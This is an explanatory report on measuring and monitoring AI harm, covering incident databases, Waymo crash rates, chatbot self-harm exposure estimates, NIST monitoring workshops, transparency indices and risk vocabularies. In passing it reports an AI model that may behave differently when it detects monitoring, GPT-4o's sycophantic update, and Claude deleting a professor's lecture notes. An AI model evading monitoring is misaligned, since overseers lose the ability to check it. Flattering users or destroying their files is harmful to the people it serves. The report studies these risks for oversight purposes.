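Both collections are growing faster. The AI Incident Database added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), and 108 in the next three months, according to Atherton's February 2026 roundup. Judging by the numbering, it added another 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July. The OECD's total was about 14,557 when its newest entry was from 25 April 2026, and about 17,048 by 16 September, according to OECD data. It grew by roughly 17 entries a day between those dates, and by 34 a day from 16 September to 10 November.

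Some of this growth comes from how people and software collect cases. Atherton says that reports about Kosovo's election led him to search for earlier incidents there. Fourteen of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo's politics, and the 148 are 39 more than in the previous three months. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events with the new one, so its total can grow even when no new incidents occur.

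Duplicates can have an even larger effect. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not describe an individual case, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

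The criteria are also loose enough to admit borderline cases. The monitor lists as hazards a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. It lists as an incident a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a professor's lecture notes, although he later recovered the files.

Severity ratings also differ between raters. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, but that is a low standard. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, which could change the apparent trends even if nobody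 adds a case.

A single entry can also represent any amount of harm. TIME reported an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour after an update in December 2025. At that rate, Grok would produce about four times as many images in one hour as there are incident numbers in the AI Incident Database.

Even a perfect list of news reports would combine several causes. Mengesha and colleagues separate them into the amount of use, the frequency of harm per use, and the chance that somebody observes and reports the harm. Roughly,

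reported incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share reported.

If use triples, harm per use halves, and the share of cases that journalists report doubles, the incident count triples (3 × ½ × 2) even though each use has become safer. The databases don't record either of the first two factors, which correspond to N and P in the earlier formula for expected harm.

The OECD partly adjusts for press attention by measuring incidents as a proportion of all news about AI. That proportion has declined, but a surge of articles about AI companies' share prices would also lower it, so the decline does not show that AI has become safer.

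### How Waymo calculates a crash rate

Driverless cars have the record of exposure that the databases lack. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company backed by Alphabet, must report crashes to the US road safety regulator, including those with only minor damage, and it publishes the distance its cars have driven. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its rate is

crashes of a given kind ÷ millions of miles driven.

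About 182 crashes with a reported injury give a rate of 0.67 per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

To compare its cars with human drivers, Waymo starts with police records and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaving out freeways. Since the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also leaves out some of its own crashes, such as those involving its parked cars, because police data do not count parked vehicles either.

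| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo had about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance could plausibly produce a count of three if the true expected number were as high as nine, but not if it were anywhere near 58.

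Adjusting for location matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so using the wrong city's benchmark could make an ordinary driver look much safer or much more dangerous than average.

An independent study also found a lower crash rate, though by a smaller margin. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although its rate in Austin was higher than theirs. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so both results could be correct.

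### What the crash rate missed

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that several cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

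Nobody was hurt in this event, so it does not count toward Waymo's injury rate. It was still a worrying near miss, because people work on foot in construction zones. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% figure could not have shown whether Waymo was safer than human drivers on them.

Incident 1547 in the AI Incident Database concerns Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California in April. The entry could not show how common the problem was, but it provided a warning about this kind of failure seven months before California acted.

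Miles are also a poor measure of exposure to this hazard. Suppose a fleet drives ten million freeway miles, meets 1,000 closures and enters five of them. It has failed only once every two million miles, but at one in every 200 closures. A road worker would want to know the second rate. Waymo's rate is still good evidence about injuries on city streets, but regulators also need separate measures for rare situations in which a car's usual performance is a poor guide to what it will do.

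### Why a chatbot has no equivalent of the mile

Miles of city driving vary in difficulty, but every mile carries some danger of a crash, and self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. Messages to a chatbot range from requests for recipes to requests for help during a suicidal crisis. If users sent ten times as many recipe requests, harm per message would fall sharply, even though people in crisis would be in the same danger. Rates per user or per hour have the same weakness.

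The harm is also harder to observe. A crash happens at a known time and place, and the car's sensors record it. The developer of a chatbot usually does not learn what a user did after reading the answer, and it may be impossible to tell whether the answer made a difference. For most types of AI harm, Mengesha and colleagues find that figures on use either do not exist or are not public.

They propose a separate exposure measure for each kind of harm. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: among the people, conversations or systems exposed to a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? For example, C could ask, "Among patients with signs of a heart attack, how many does the assistant tell to wait each month?" The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, preferably from direct measurements, otherwise from partial sources or expert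 judgement. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

The researchers tried this on US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to the estimated number of Americans who use any chatbot. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how many replies encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

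| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half, much as in the example of the clinics' expansion.

The estimates are rough. The decline in the share comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests, which used challenging conversations and may therefore exaggerate how often ordinary replies are harmful. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, whose share of users was falling. The numerator counts bad replies rather than injuries. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability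 that both had risen. They could not classify the trend in the remaining cases.

The method works less well for deliberate attacks. The researchers could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers do not report their attempts and failed attacks often go unrecorded. For accidental harm, the main obstacle is access to data. A chatbot company could count conversations about medical emergencies or suicide far more accurately than outsiders can estimate them, but it has commercial and legal reasons to keep the figures private.

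### What company annual reports measure

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to examine 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

The researchers called these statements substantive if they described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard. Most of the others named an area of concern, such as regulation, without explaining how harm might occur or what the company was doing about it.

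The increase does not show that AI became fifteen times as risky. Companies write annual reports for shareholders and regulators, and the AI risk they reported most often in 2025 was strategic or competitive, which mainly threatens the company itself. Reporting customs also affect the count. AI risk appeared in 57.8% of reports from companies tagged as part of London's main market, but in only 6.4% of those from its more lightly regulated market for smaller companies. Among data infrastructure companies, 55% of reports described using AI and 10% mentioned it as a risk. Jaworski and Sutton cannot tell from the text whether a company that omits AI risk failed to notice it, chose not to disclose it, or had little to disclose.

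The language model flagged possible AI-caused incidents in seven of the 9,821 reports, but the researchers checked the passages by hand and found real incidents in only four. They attribute the low count to where companies report incidents, not to incidents being rare, and recommend looking for them in court filings, enforcement records and incident databases.

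## Monitoring a deployed system and passing information between the parties

To notice a problem before it injures many patients, C has to measure its assistant in daily use and find out what A and B have measured. C would learn little about its own assistant from news stories or other companies' annual reports.

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after it has gone into operation. Rao and colleagues, whose report NIST published in March 2026, count a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working use, so a pilot at one clinic qualifies. Three other activities overlap with monitoring:

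- *Testing* uses inputs that the tester has chosen. B can test the assistant before launch, and if it repeats the test on the live assistant every week, that is also monitoring.
- *Auditing* is an independent check against stated criteria. An auditor might examine whether C's nurses really review as many answers as C claims.
- *Incident reporting* informs somebody else about a particular event. Monitoring may uncover the event, but it can also reveal a worsening trend before anyone comes to harm.

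The exact boundaries of monitoring are unsettled, and Rao and colleagues list its relationship to auditing among the field's open questions. They limit monitoring to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, which excludes the spread of models through the economy. Monitoring in this sense would show C how its assistant performs, but not show a regulator how many clinic networks depend on the same model.

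### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 outside experts. The third had 157 participants, and academic researchers were the largest group. The team also reviewed 87 papers, sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring, and noted what was missing or difficult in each.

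| Category | What C might ask | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still recognise emergencies? | Drift is hard to detect; correct answers to compare with arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Does it respond promptly at night? | Records lie scattered across different computer systems |
| Human factors | Do nurses and patients understand its answers and trust them to the right degree? | Researchers know little about users' intentions or how people and AI influence each other; many users ignore surveys |
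| Security | Can an outsider manipulate it? | A system may behave differently when it is being monitored |
| Compliance | Do C and its patients use it as the law and the contracts allow? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms; policies keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it improve health across the region? | Measures of benefit are new; incident records miss harm spread thinly over many people |

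Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The comparison is only weak evidence of this, since different attendees could have made different comments. But human factors matter to C, whose patients could suffer twice as many injuries if nurses and patients came to trust the assistant too much.

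Some difficulties affect all six categories. Participants lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure. A measure that suits one use may be useless for another. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a change. Suppliers release new features faster than people can review them. Monitoring requires computing power and skilled staff, and one participant doubted that customers had any incentive to pay for it as an extra feature.

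Rao and colleagues leave open who should monitor a system, who should fix the problems they find, and how much of this work users should do. In the clinic example, no single party could do all the work, because none sees both the changes to the model and the injuries. An outside evaluator could combine the parties' records, though one workshop participant said that such evaluations are often "one-off events".

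### Three kinds of information and what blocks them

The parties need to know where a model is in use, how people use it, and what harm results. Different parties hold different kinds of this information.

| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it, and why | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model is integrated | B knows its customers; C knows which desks and websites offer the assistant | A, to warn the right people about a fault; regulators, to find shared dependence | Trade secrets, confidentiality clauses |
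| How people use it | A and B hold the conversations; C knows its staff's routines | All three, to test the cases that actually occur | Privacy, promises to customers, cost |
| What harm results | C, hospitals and patients | A and B, to repair the model and the filter | Fear of liability, privacy, cost |

If A discovers that its model misreads jaw pain, it can warn B. But A may not know that B's product gives medical advice, and A probably cannot warn C, which lies beyond A's accountability horizon. B might treat its customer list as a trade secret, especially if A also sells a health assistant. C's contract might also forbid B from naming C as a customer.

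Even C does not know about some uses. Participants in the NIST workshops described employees who use AI services on personal devices or accounts. If a nurse did this, C's records would not show it. One participant called models that anyone can download "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing information about how a system is used. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, whom Rao and colleagues cite, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. A developer may also have promised its business customers not to share their information.

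Removing names does not always solve this, because times and other details can identify a person. If C reported that a woman of 84 had asked about chest pain at 3 a.m. in a village with one clinic, her neighbours could guess who she was. Monthly totals would protect her, but A could not learn from them which words the model had misinterpreted. Anthropic describes the same trade-off between privacy and detail for Clio, its tool for studying conversations in aggregate.

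Information about harm is the hardest to obtain, partly because collecting it takes so much time. Each month, 400 patients consult the assistant with signs of a heart attack. If each hospital record took 15 minutes to find and read, C would need 100 hours a month to learn what happened to them. C might also prefer not to know, because a file showing that the assistant had delayed a patient's treatment would help A repair the model but could also help the patient's lawyer.

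Contracts could remove some of these obstacles. C could require B to say which model version produced each answer, and B could require A to announce changes in advance. C could also agree to send A and B a few facts about each dangerous answer, such as the type of symptom and whether a nurse intervened, without sharing the conversation. The parties would still need a reason to sign, and C may have too little bargaining power to demand anything from A.

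### What developers disclose about use

Developers of large models publish little of this information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Three groups of indicators correspond roughly to the three kinds of information. The "impact" group mostly covers which products and organisations use the model. "Usage data" covers how much people use it, for what and where. "Post-deployment monitoring" covers whether the company discloses security and misuse incidents, accepts feedback and protects outside researchers who look for flaws. The table shows the share of indicators that selected companies satisfied.

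| Company | Impact (where) | Usage data (how) | Post-deployment monitoring (channels for reporting harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 86% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 60% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 14% | 20% | 71% |
| Google | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| Meta | 14% | 0% | 29% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 29% | 25% | 43% |

No indicator covers how many people a model has harmed, so a developer could get a perfect score without disclosing that number. A company can also score highly without having the information, because Wan and colleagues give credit to a developer that admits it lacks a fact and names the party that holds it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. No company published detailed figures on the amount of use.

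The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop is not a reliable measure of change because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, made several stricter and added companies they had not scored before. Seven companies submitted reports, compared with 14 the year before. Still, some companies did become more secretive. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training.

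All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, which should help B. At least six did not disclose how they number versions and retire old ones, so their customers might not know whether they were still using the version they had tested. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about capabilities partly because they fear lawsuits.

More recent evidence suggests some progress in public information about usage. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 developers and concluded that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, thanks largely to a few leading companies. But the prevalence of harms and serious incidents is still unknown. Developers report AI-related child sexual abuse material and some security incidents,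 but they often overlook broader harm to users. C would therefore learn more from public sources about what people ask chatbots than about how often the answers harm them.

### When to reassess

Even if information reaches the right party, someone has to decide when it justifies a new assessment. Rao and colleagues found no agreement on whether new assessments should happen on set dates or in response to events. There are four obvious triggers.

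| Trigger | Useful for | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Slow changes that nobody notices | Anything that happens soon after a review |
| A version change | Planned updates | Unannounced updates; changes in patients or staff |
| An indicator that crosses a limit | Drift and growing misuse, if someone measures them | Harms that nobody chose to measure |
| An incident or near miss | Failures that nobody foresaw | Rare dangers that have not yet caused an event |

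A review on a fixed date is simple to require but may come late. If a change added five injuries a month and could happen at any time of year, an annual review would detect it after six months on average, when about 30 more patients had been injured. With monthly reviews, the average would be two or three patients. C could more easily do a short monthly check of a few indicators than a full assessment every month.

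Because suppliers decide when a version number changes, B also needs its weekly test with fixed questions. C has to watch for changes outside the software, such as a new group of patients or a shortage of nurses.

An indicator can prompt action before injuries accumulate, but C has to set the limit in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI usefully recommend pairing each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching level.

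For instance, C might tolerate two injuries a month among its 400 patients with signs of a heart attack. If the assistant gives five of them dangerous advice, nurses and the patients' own caution must prevent injury in three cases, or 60%. If it gives ten of them dangerous advice, they must prevent eight injuries, or 80%. If that isn't achievable, C would have to suspend the service or limit its use. The researchers recommend a safety margin, so C should act before the tenth dangerous answer. Sequential tests would let C check the count often without raising too many false alarms.

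An incident should prompt at least a limited reassessment even if every indicator looks normal, because it may reveal a danger that C had not thought to measure. Near misses, such as Waymo's in the closed construction zones, should do the same. C could not practically reassess the whole assistant every time a nurse corrected an answer, but it could investigate each new type of error and use an indicator to track the types it already knows.

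### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers decide some of these matters before a change happens. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled device software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan as part of its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure. The plan has three parts:

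- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result, decide whether the result is good enough and introduce the update.
- The *impact assessment* sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

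If this were a medical device in the United States, B might plan to retrain the assistant's emergency filter every three months on newly confirmed heart attacks. The protocol could require each new filter to catch at least as many emergencies as the authorised one on cases B had kept out of training, with separate results for women and men. If a filter failed, B would keep the old one. B would need to go back to the FDA before the assistant could start recommending doses of heart medicine, because a plan normally can't cover a new purpose for a device.

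These plans combine several triggers, set the response to each in advance, and let B repair a known weakness quickly. They work best when one manufacturer controls a product with a narrow purpose and can predict how it will change.

General-purpose models seldom meet those conditions. A cannot list the intended uses of a model that thousands of companies may adapt, and one round of training can change its answers on every subject. B could promise to test each new version of A's model before adopting it, but could not describe in advance what A would change. If A withdrew the old version before B had finished testing, B might have to choose between an untested assistant and none.

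A protocol can also detect only the faults its tests cover. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so a plan based on its usual tests would have allowed the update. Crabtree and colleagues also warned that a series of approved updates can add up to a substantial modification. For a general-purpose model, a realistic plan might cover one kind of change in one product, such as B's filter, and leave A's larger updates to a fresh assessment.

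### How developers of the most advanced models reassess

Makers of the most advanced models describe in their safety frameworks how they reassess risk. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group for each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall was avoidable.

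The researchers expected companies to keep checking their safeguards even when a model stayed the same, because outsiders may discover new attacks or build more powerful software around it. The part of the assessment that included this monitoring had a median score of 21%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They focused their frameworks on a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not explain how they would notice others.

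The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and now publishes regular risk reports, so readers can follow its assessments over time.

The second report appeared in August 2026 and covered February to July. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. The safeguard had been weaker than Anthropic believed, so the company corrected its estimate for a period that was already over.

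METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed the part of these reports on AI speeding up AI research. In its review of the February report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up the research substantially before fully automating it. The August report did address this speed-up, and its public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

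METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

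In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report's wording was compatible with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt about whether the true figure was below two. When an estimate is this close to a limit, readers need to see both the number and its uncertainty.

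In a separate estimate for October, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Comparing this estimate with the August statement would not show how much the pace had changed since July, because some or all of the difference may come from METR reading the evidence differently.

Outsiders cannot easily check either figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it was and was not free to discuss.

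This arrangement is one way to deal with trade secrets, because a reviewer can examine confidential records and publish a judgement. Its value depends on the reviewer's access and independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had less evidence to challenge the company's account. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. B and C could appoint a similar reviewer for A's model if they shared the cost with A's other customers.

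### Surveillance and misleading measures

Critics can object that monitoring a chatbot means reading private conversations. This is a serious objection in health care, where patients describe symptoms they may have told nobody else about. Monitoring could also make the assistant less safe. A man with chest pain might not mention that he had taken cocaine if he thought the clinic would read his answers, and the assistant would lack a fact it needed.

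The parties can monitor a great deal without reading individual conversations. Partnership on AI finds that developers who host their own services can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. C could also analyse the conversations on its own computers and send B and A only totals. But totals are of limited use for investigating a new kind of error, so someone will occasionally have to read a patient's words. C could restrict this to a few trained staff, ask for consent where possible, delete the text after a fixed time and forbid its use for advertising or for disciplining nurses.

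The other objection, raised by workshop participants, is that people start to manipulate a measure once it has consequences for them. Economists call this Goodhart's law. If C paid B a bonus for missing fewer emergencies, B could make the assistant send everyone to hospital. It would then miss no emergencies, but ambulances would carry thousands of people with colds. Participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easiest to find. C might count complaints because they arrive unprompted, and overlook patients who were too ill to complain.

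C can make manipulation harder by tracking pairs of measures where lowering one tends to raise the other, such as missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. It can also change some of the test cases without notice and have an outsider check a random sample of medical records. These precautions are less effective if the AI model behaves differently when it detects monitoring, a possibility that Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to security monitoring. Hospital diagnoses would still be useful, because such a model could not change what doctors later found.

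## Whether a common risk vocabulary is feasible and what it should contain

A, B and C can agree to exchange records and still misread each other's entries. Many people therefore want a "common vocabulary" for AI risk, but they use the phrase to mean five different things.

| Type | What it contains | What it would let A and C do |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Terms and their definitions | Write a contract in which "deployer" and "evaluate" each have one meaning |
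| Classification of risks | Categories for sorting risks | File similar failures under the same heading and look for gaps |
| Machine-readable ontology | Concepts and the relations between them, in a form that software can process | Search and combine their records automatically |
| Table of equivalents | Matching terms from different frameworks | Keep their own terms and translate each other's |
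| Agreed way of measuring | Rules on what to count, among whom, over what period and with which safeguards | Compare their numbers |

Two risk estimates are comparable only if the parties agree on how to measure risk. Suppose A and C share everything else in the table. They both define risk as Guide 51 does, they put delayed heart attack treatment in the same category, and their software can read both records. A reports a 3% chance of lasting injury because doctors judged that 12 of 400 written test cases would have ended in injury without B's filter. C reports 0.5% because two of 400 real patients were injured, with the filter and the nurses helping to protect them. The sixfold difference could be due to the patients, the safeguards or the doctors' judgement, and A and C cannot tell which from their shared terms.

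To compare this one risk, they would have to agree on which patients to count, what a lasting injury is and how long to wait for it to appear, but they would not need a general glossary. The other tools become more useful as the number of risks and companies grows.

Agreement on measurement may also be harder to reach. Saeri and colleagues used a five-level severity scale in their survey of 272 experts, and they expect that agreeing on such a scale would require its own study.

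### The AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, a public database led by researchers at MIT, is the broadest attempt at a classification. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched academic databases and asked experts for existing lists of AI risks. The 74 documents they kept contained 1,725 risks, and the same name sometimes referred to different problems. "Privacy", for example, could mean a model leaking its training data or freedom from government surveillance. The researchers then tried to sort the risks using two published classifications, and changed the categories until the risks fitted.

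- The *causal classification* records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" category.
- The *domain classification* has 24 types of risk in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of the AI system itself.

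The 24 types would be a useful checklist for B when it looks for risks it has missed, because the frameworks in the database cover only eight of the types on average.

Classifying a particular case is harder. The assistant's advice to wait until morning during a heart attack could count as "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness", or "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions medical emergencies. If the assistant misread heart attacks more often in women, "unequal performance across groups" would also fit. Slattery and colleagues accept that some risks span several domains, so A, B and C could choose different types without any of them being wrong.

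The causal classification has a similar problem with updates, because a model that A keeps retraining is both in development and in use. The database also leaves out how likely and how severe each risk is. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) adds that the Repository does not show how to measure individual risks and was never meant to.

### From ISO terms to machine-readable records

ISO's vocabularies are glossaries that committees write by consensus. ISO 31073 defines general risk terms, such as "consequence" and "likelihood", and ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO's risk management standards with the safety frameworks of five AI developers. It finds that the standards have mature terms but are often abstract, and that the developers' frameworks contain concrete procedures, often without defining risk explicitly.

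The AI Act's definitions overlap with those in ISO/IEC 22989 but do not always match them. Golpayegani and colleagues combined both sets of definitions in two vocabularies that software can read. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) contains 56 general concepts, such as "AI system" and "risk control", and the relations between them. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds about 400 narrower terms, including purposes, sources of risk and safeguards.

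The researchers gave the AI Act's definitions priority, used ISO's where the Act had none, and wrote some of their own. ISO defines a consequence by its effect on objectives, so they added "impact" for effects on people, society and the environment. For C, a negligence claim would be a consequence, and the woman's heart damage would be an impact.

Their sample record describes a fictional program that watches students for signs of cheating in online exams. It lists the version, date, provider, deployer, users and affected people, along with a risk (lower accuracy for darker skin) and a safeguard (bias testing). It names some measures of accuracy but, as printed in the paper, gives no number of students, period or baseline. Another university could find the record by searching for exam software, but could not tell from it whether its own program was riskier.

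Golpayegani and colleagues tested the vocabularies on only three examples, including a facial recognition check that Uber used on its drivers. Others have since reused AIRO in 22 of 63 publications that cite it, and VAIR in eight of 58.

### Tables of equivalents

The glossary to the OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI compares the terms in OECD standards with those of NIST, ISO, the AI Act and the United Nations instead of replacing any of them. It describes the differences and states which meaning the guidance adopts.

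The frameworks mostly agree about procedures, although they name them differently. NIST's "map" roughly corresponds to "define", "identify" or "scope" in other frameworks. The term "risk" is harder to match across frameworks. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies extend it to harm that a company is directly linked to through its business relationships. Under that definition, C would have to consider harm to the workers who label A's training data, which an assessment of C's own operations could leave out.

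CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included a one-page comparison of terms for the US Defense Department in its *Summary of A Common Language for Responsible AI*. It suggested that the department adopt six terms from a draft of NIST's framework, including "accuracy" and "robustness", adapt three of its own terms to NIST's, and keep two that are specific to its work, "responsible" and "traceable".

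### Do people classify the same case alike?

A classification supports comparisons only if different people put the same case in the same category. Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users of the Repository do so. Other researchers have measured this kind of agreement while using its categories or similar ones.

The percentage of cases on which people agree can mislead when a category is rare. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people labelled 300 records of how organisations responded to AI incidents. For the category "conflict of interest protections", they agreed on 291 records, or 97%. But on 290 of those, they agreed only that the label did not apply. At least one of them applied it to ten records, and both applied it to just one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

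κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₒ is 0.970 and Pₑ is 0.964, so kappa is only 0.17. For another category, "risk disclosure", it was 0.79.

When people can choose several labels for one case, researchers often measure agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels both people chose divided by the number at least one of them chose. If two people each choose three labels and have two in common, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

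Two teams applied the Repository's 24 types to company documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 200 large companies' public documents for acknowledgements of AI risk. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three other studies used their own categories: *EvoRiskBench* (2026) for attacks on AI agents, *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) for requirements in the AI Act, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) for security incidents.

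| Study | Who classified what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, *Unmitigated?* | People judging whether a passage acknowledges any AI risk | Kappa 0.43–0.72 |
| The same | People choosing among the 24 types | Jaccard 0.48–0.64 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | A language model and a person labelling 100 incidents | Kappa 0.92 |
| The same | Two language models choosing among the 24 types | Kappa 0.88–0.90 |
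| *EvoRiskBench* | 20 specialists judging how six attacks entered a system | Kappa 0.90 |
| The same | The same specialists judging the effects of five attacks | Kappa 0.72 |
| *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* | Four people sorting 87 requirements into three classes | Kappa 0.69 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Three people labelling five incidents | Jaccard 0.71 on average |

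People agreed only moderately when they chose among the Repository's 24 types. Language models with detailed instructions were more consistent. In *Unmitigated?*, the model agreed with people more closely than people agreed with each other. A, B and C could therefore have one model classify all their records, but they would still need people to check a sample, because a model can make the same mistake every time. The two models that Allmendinger and colleagues compared also came from the same company, so they may share some errors.

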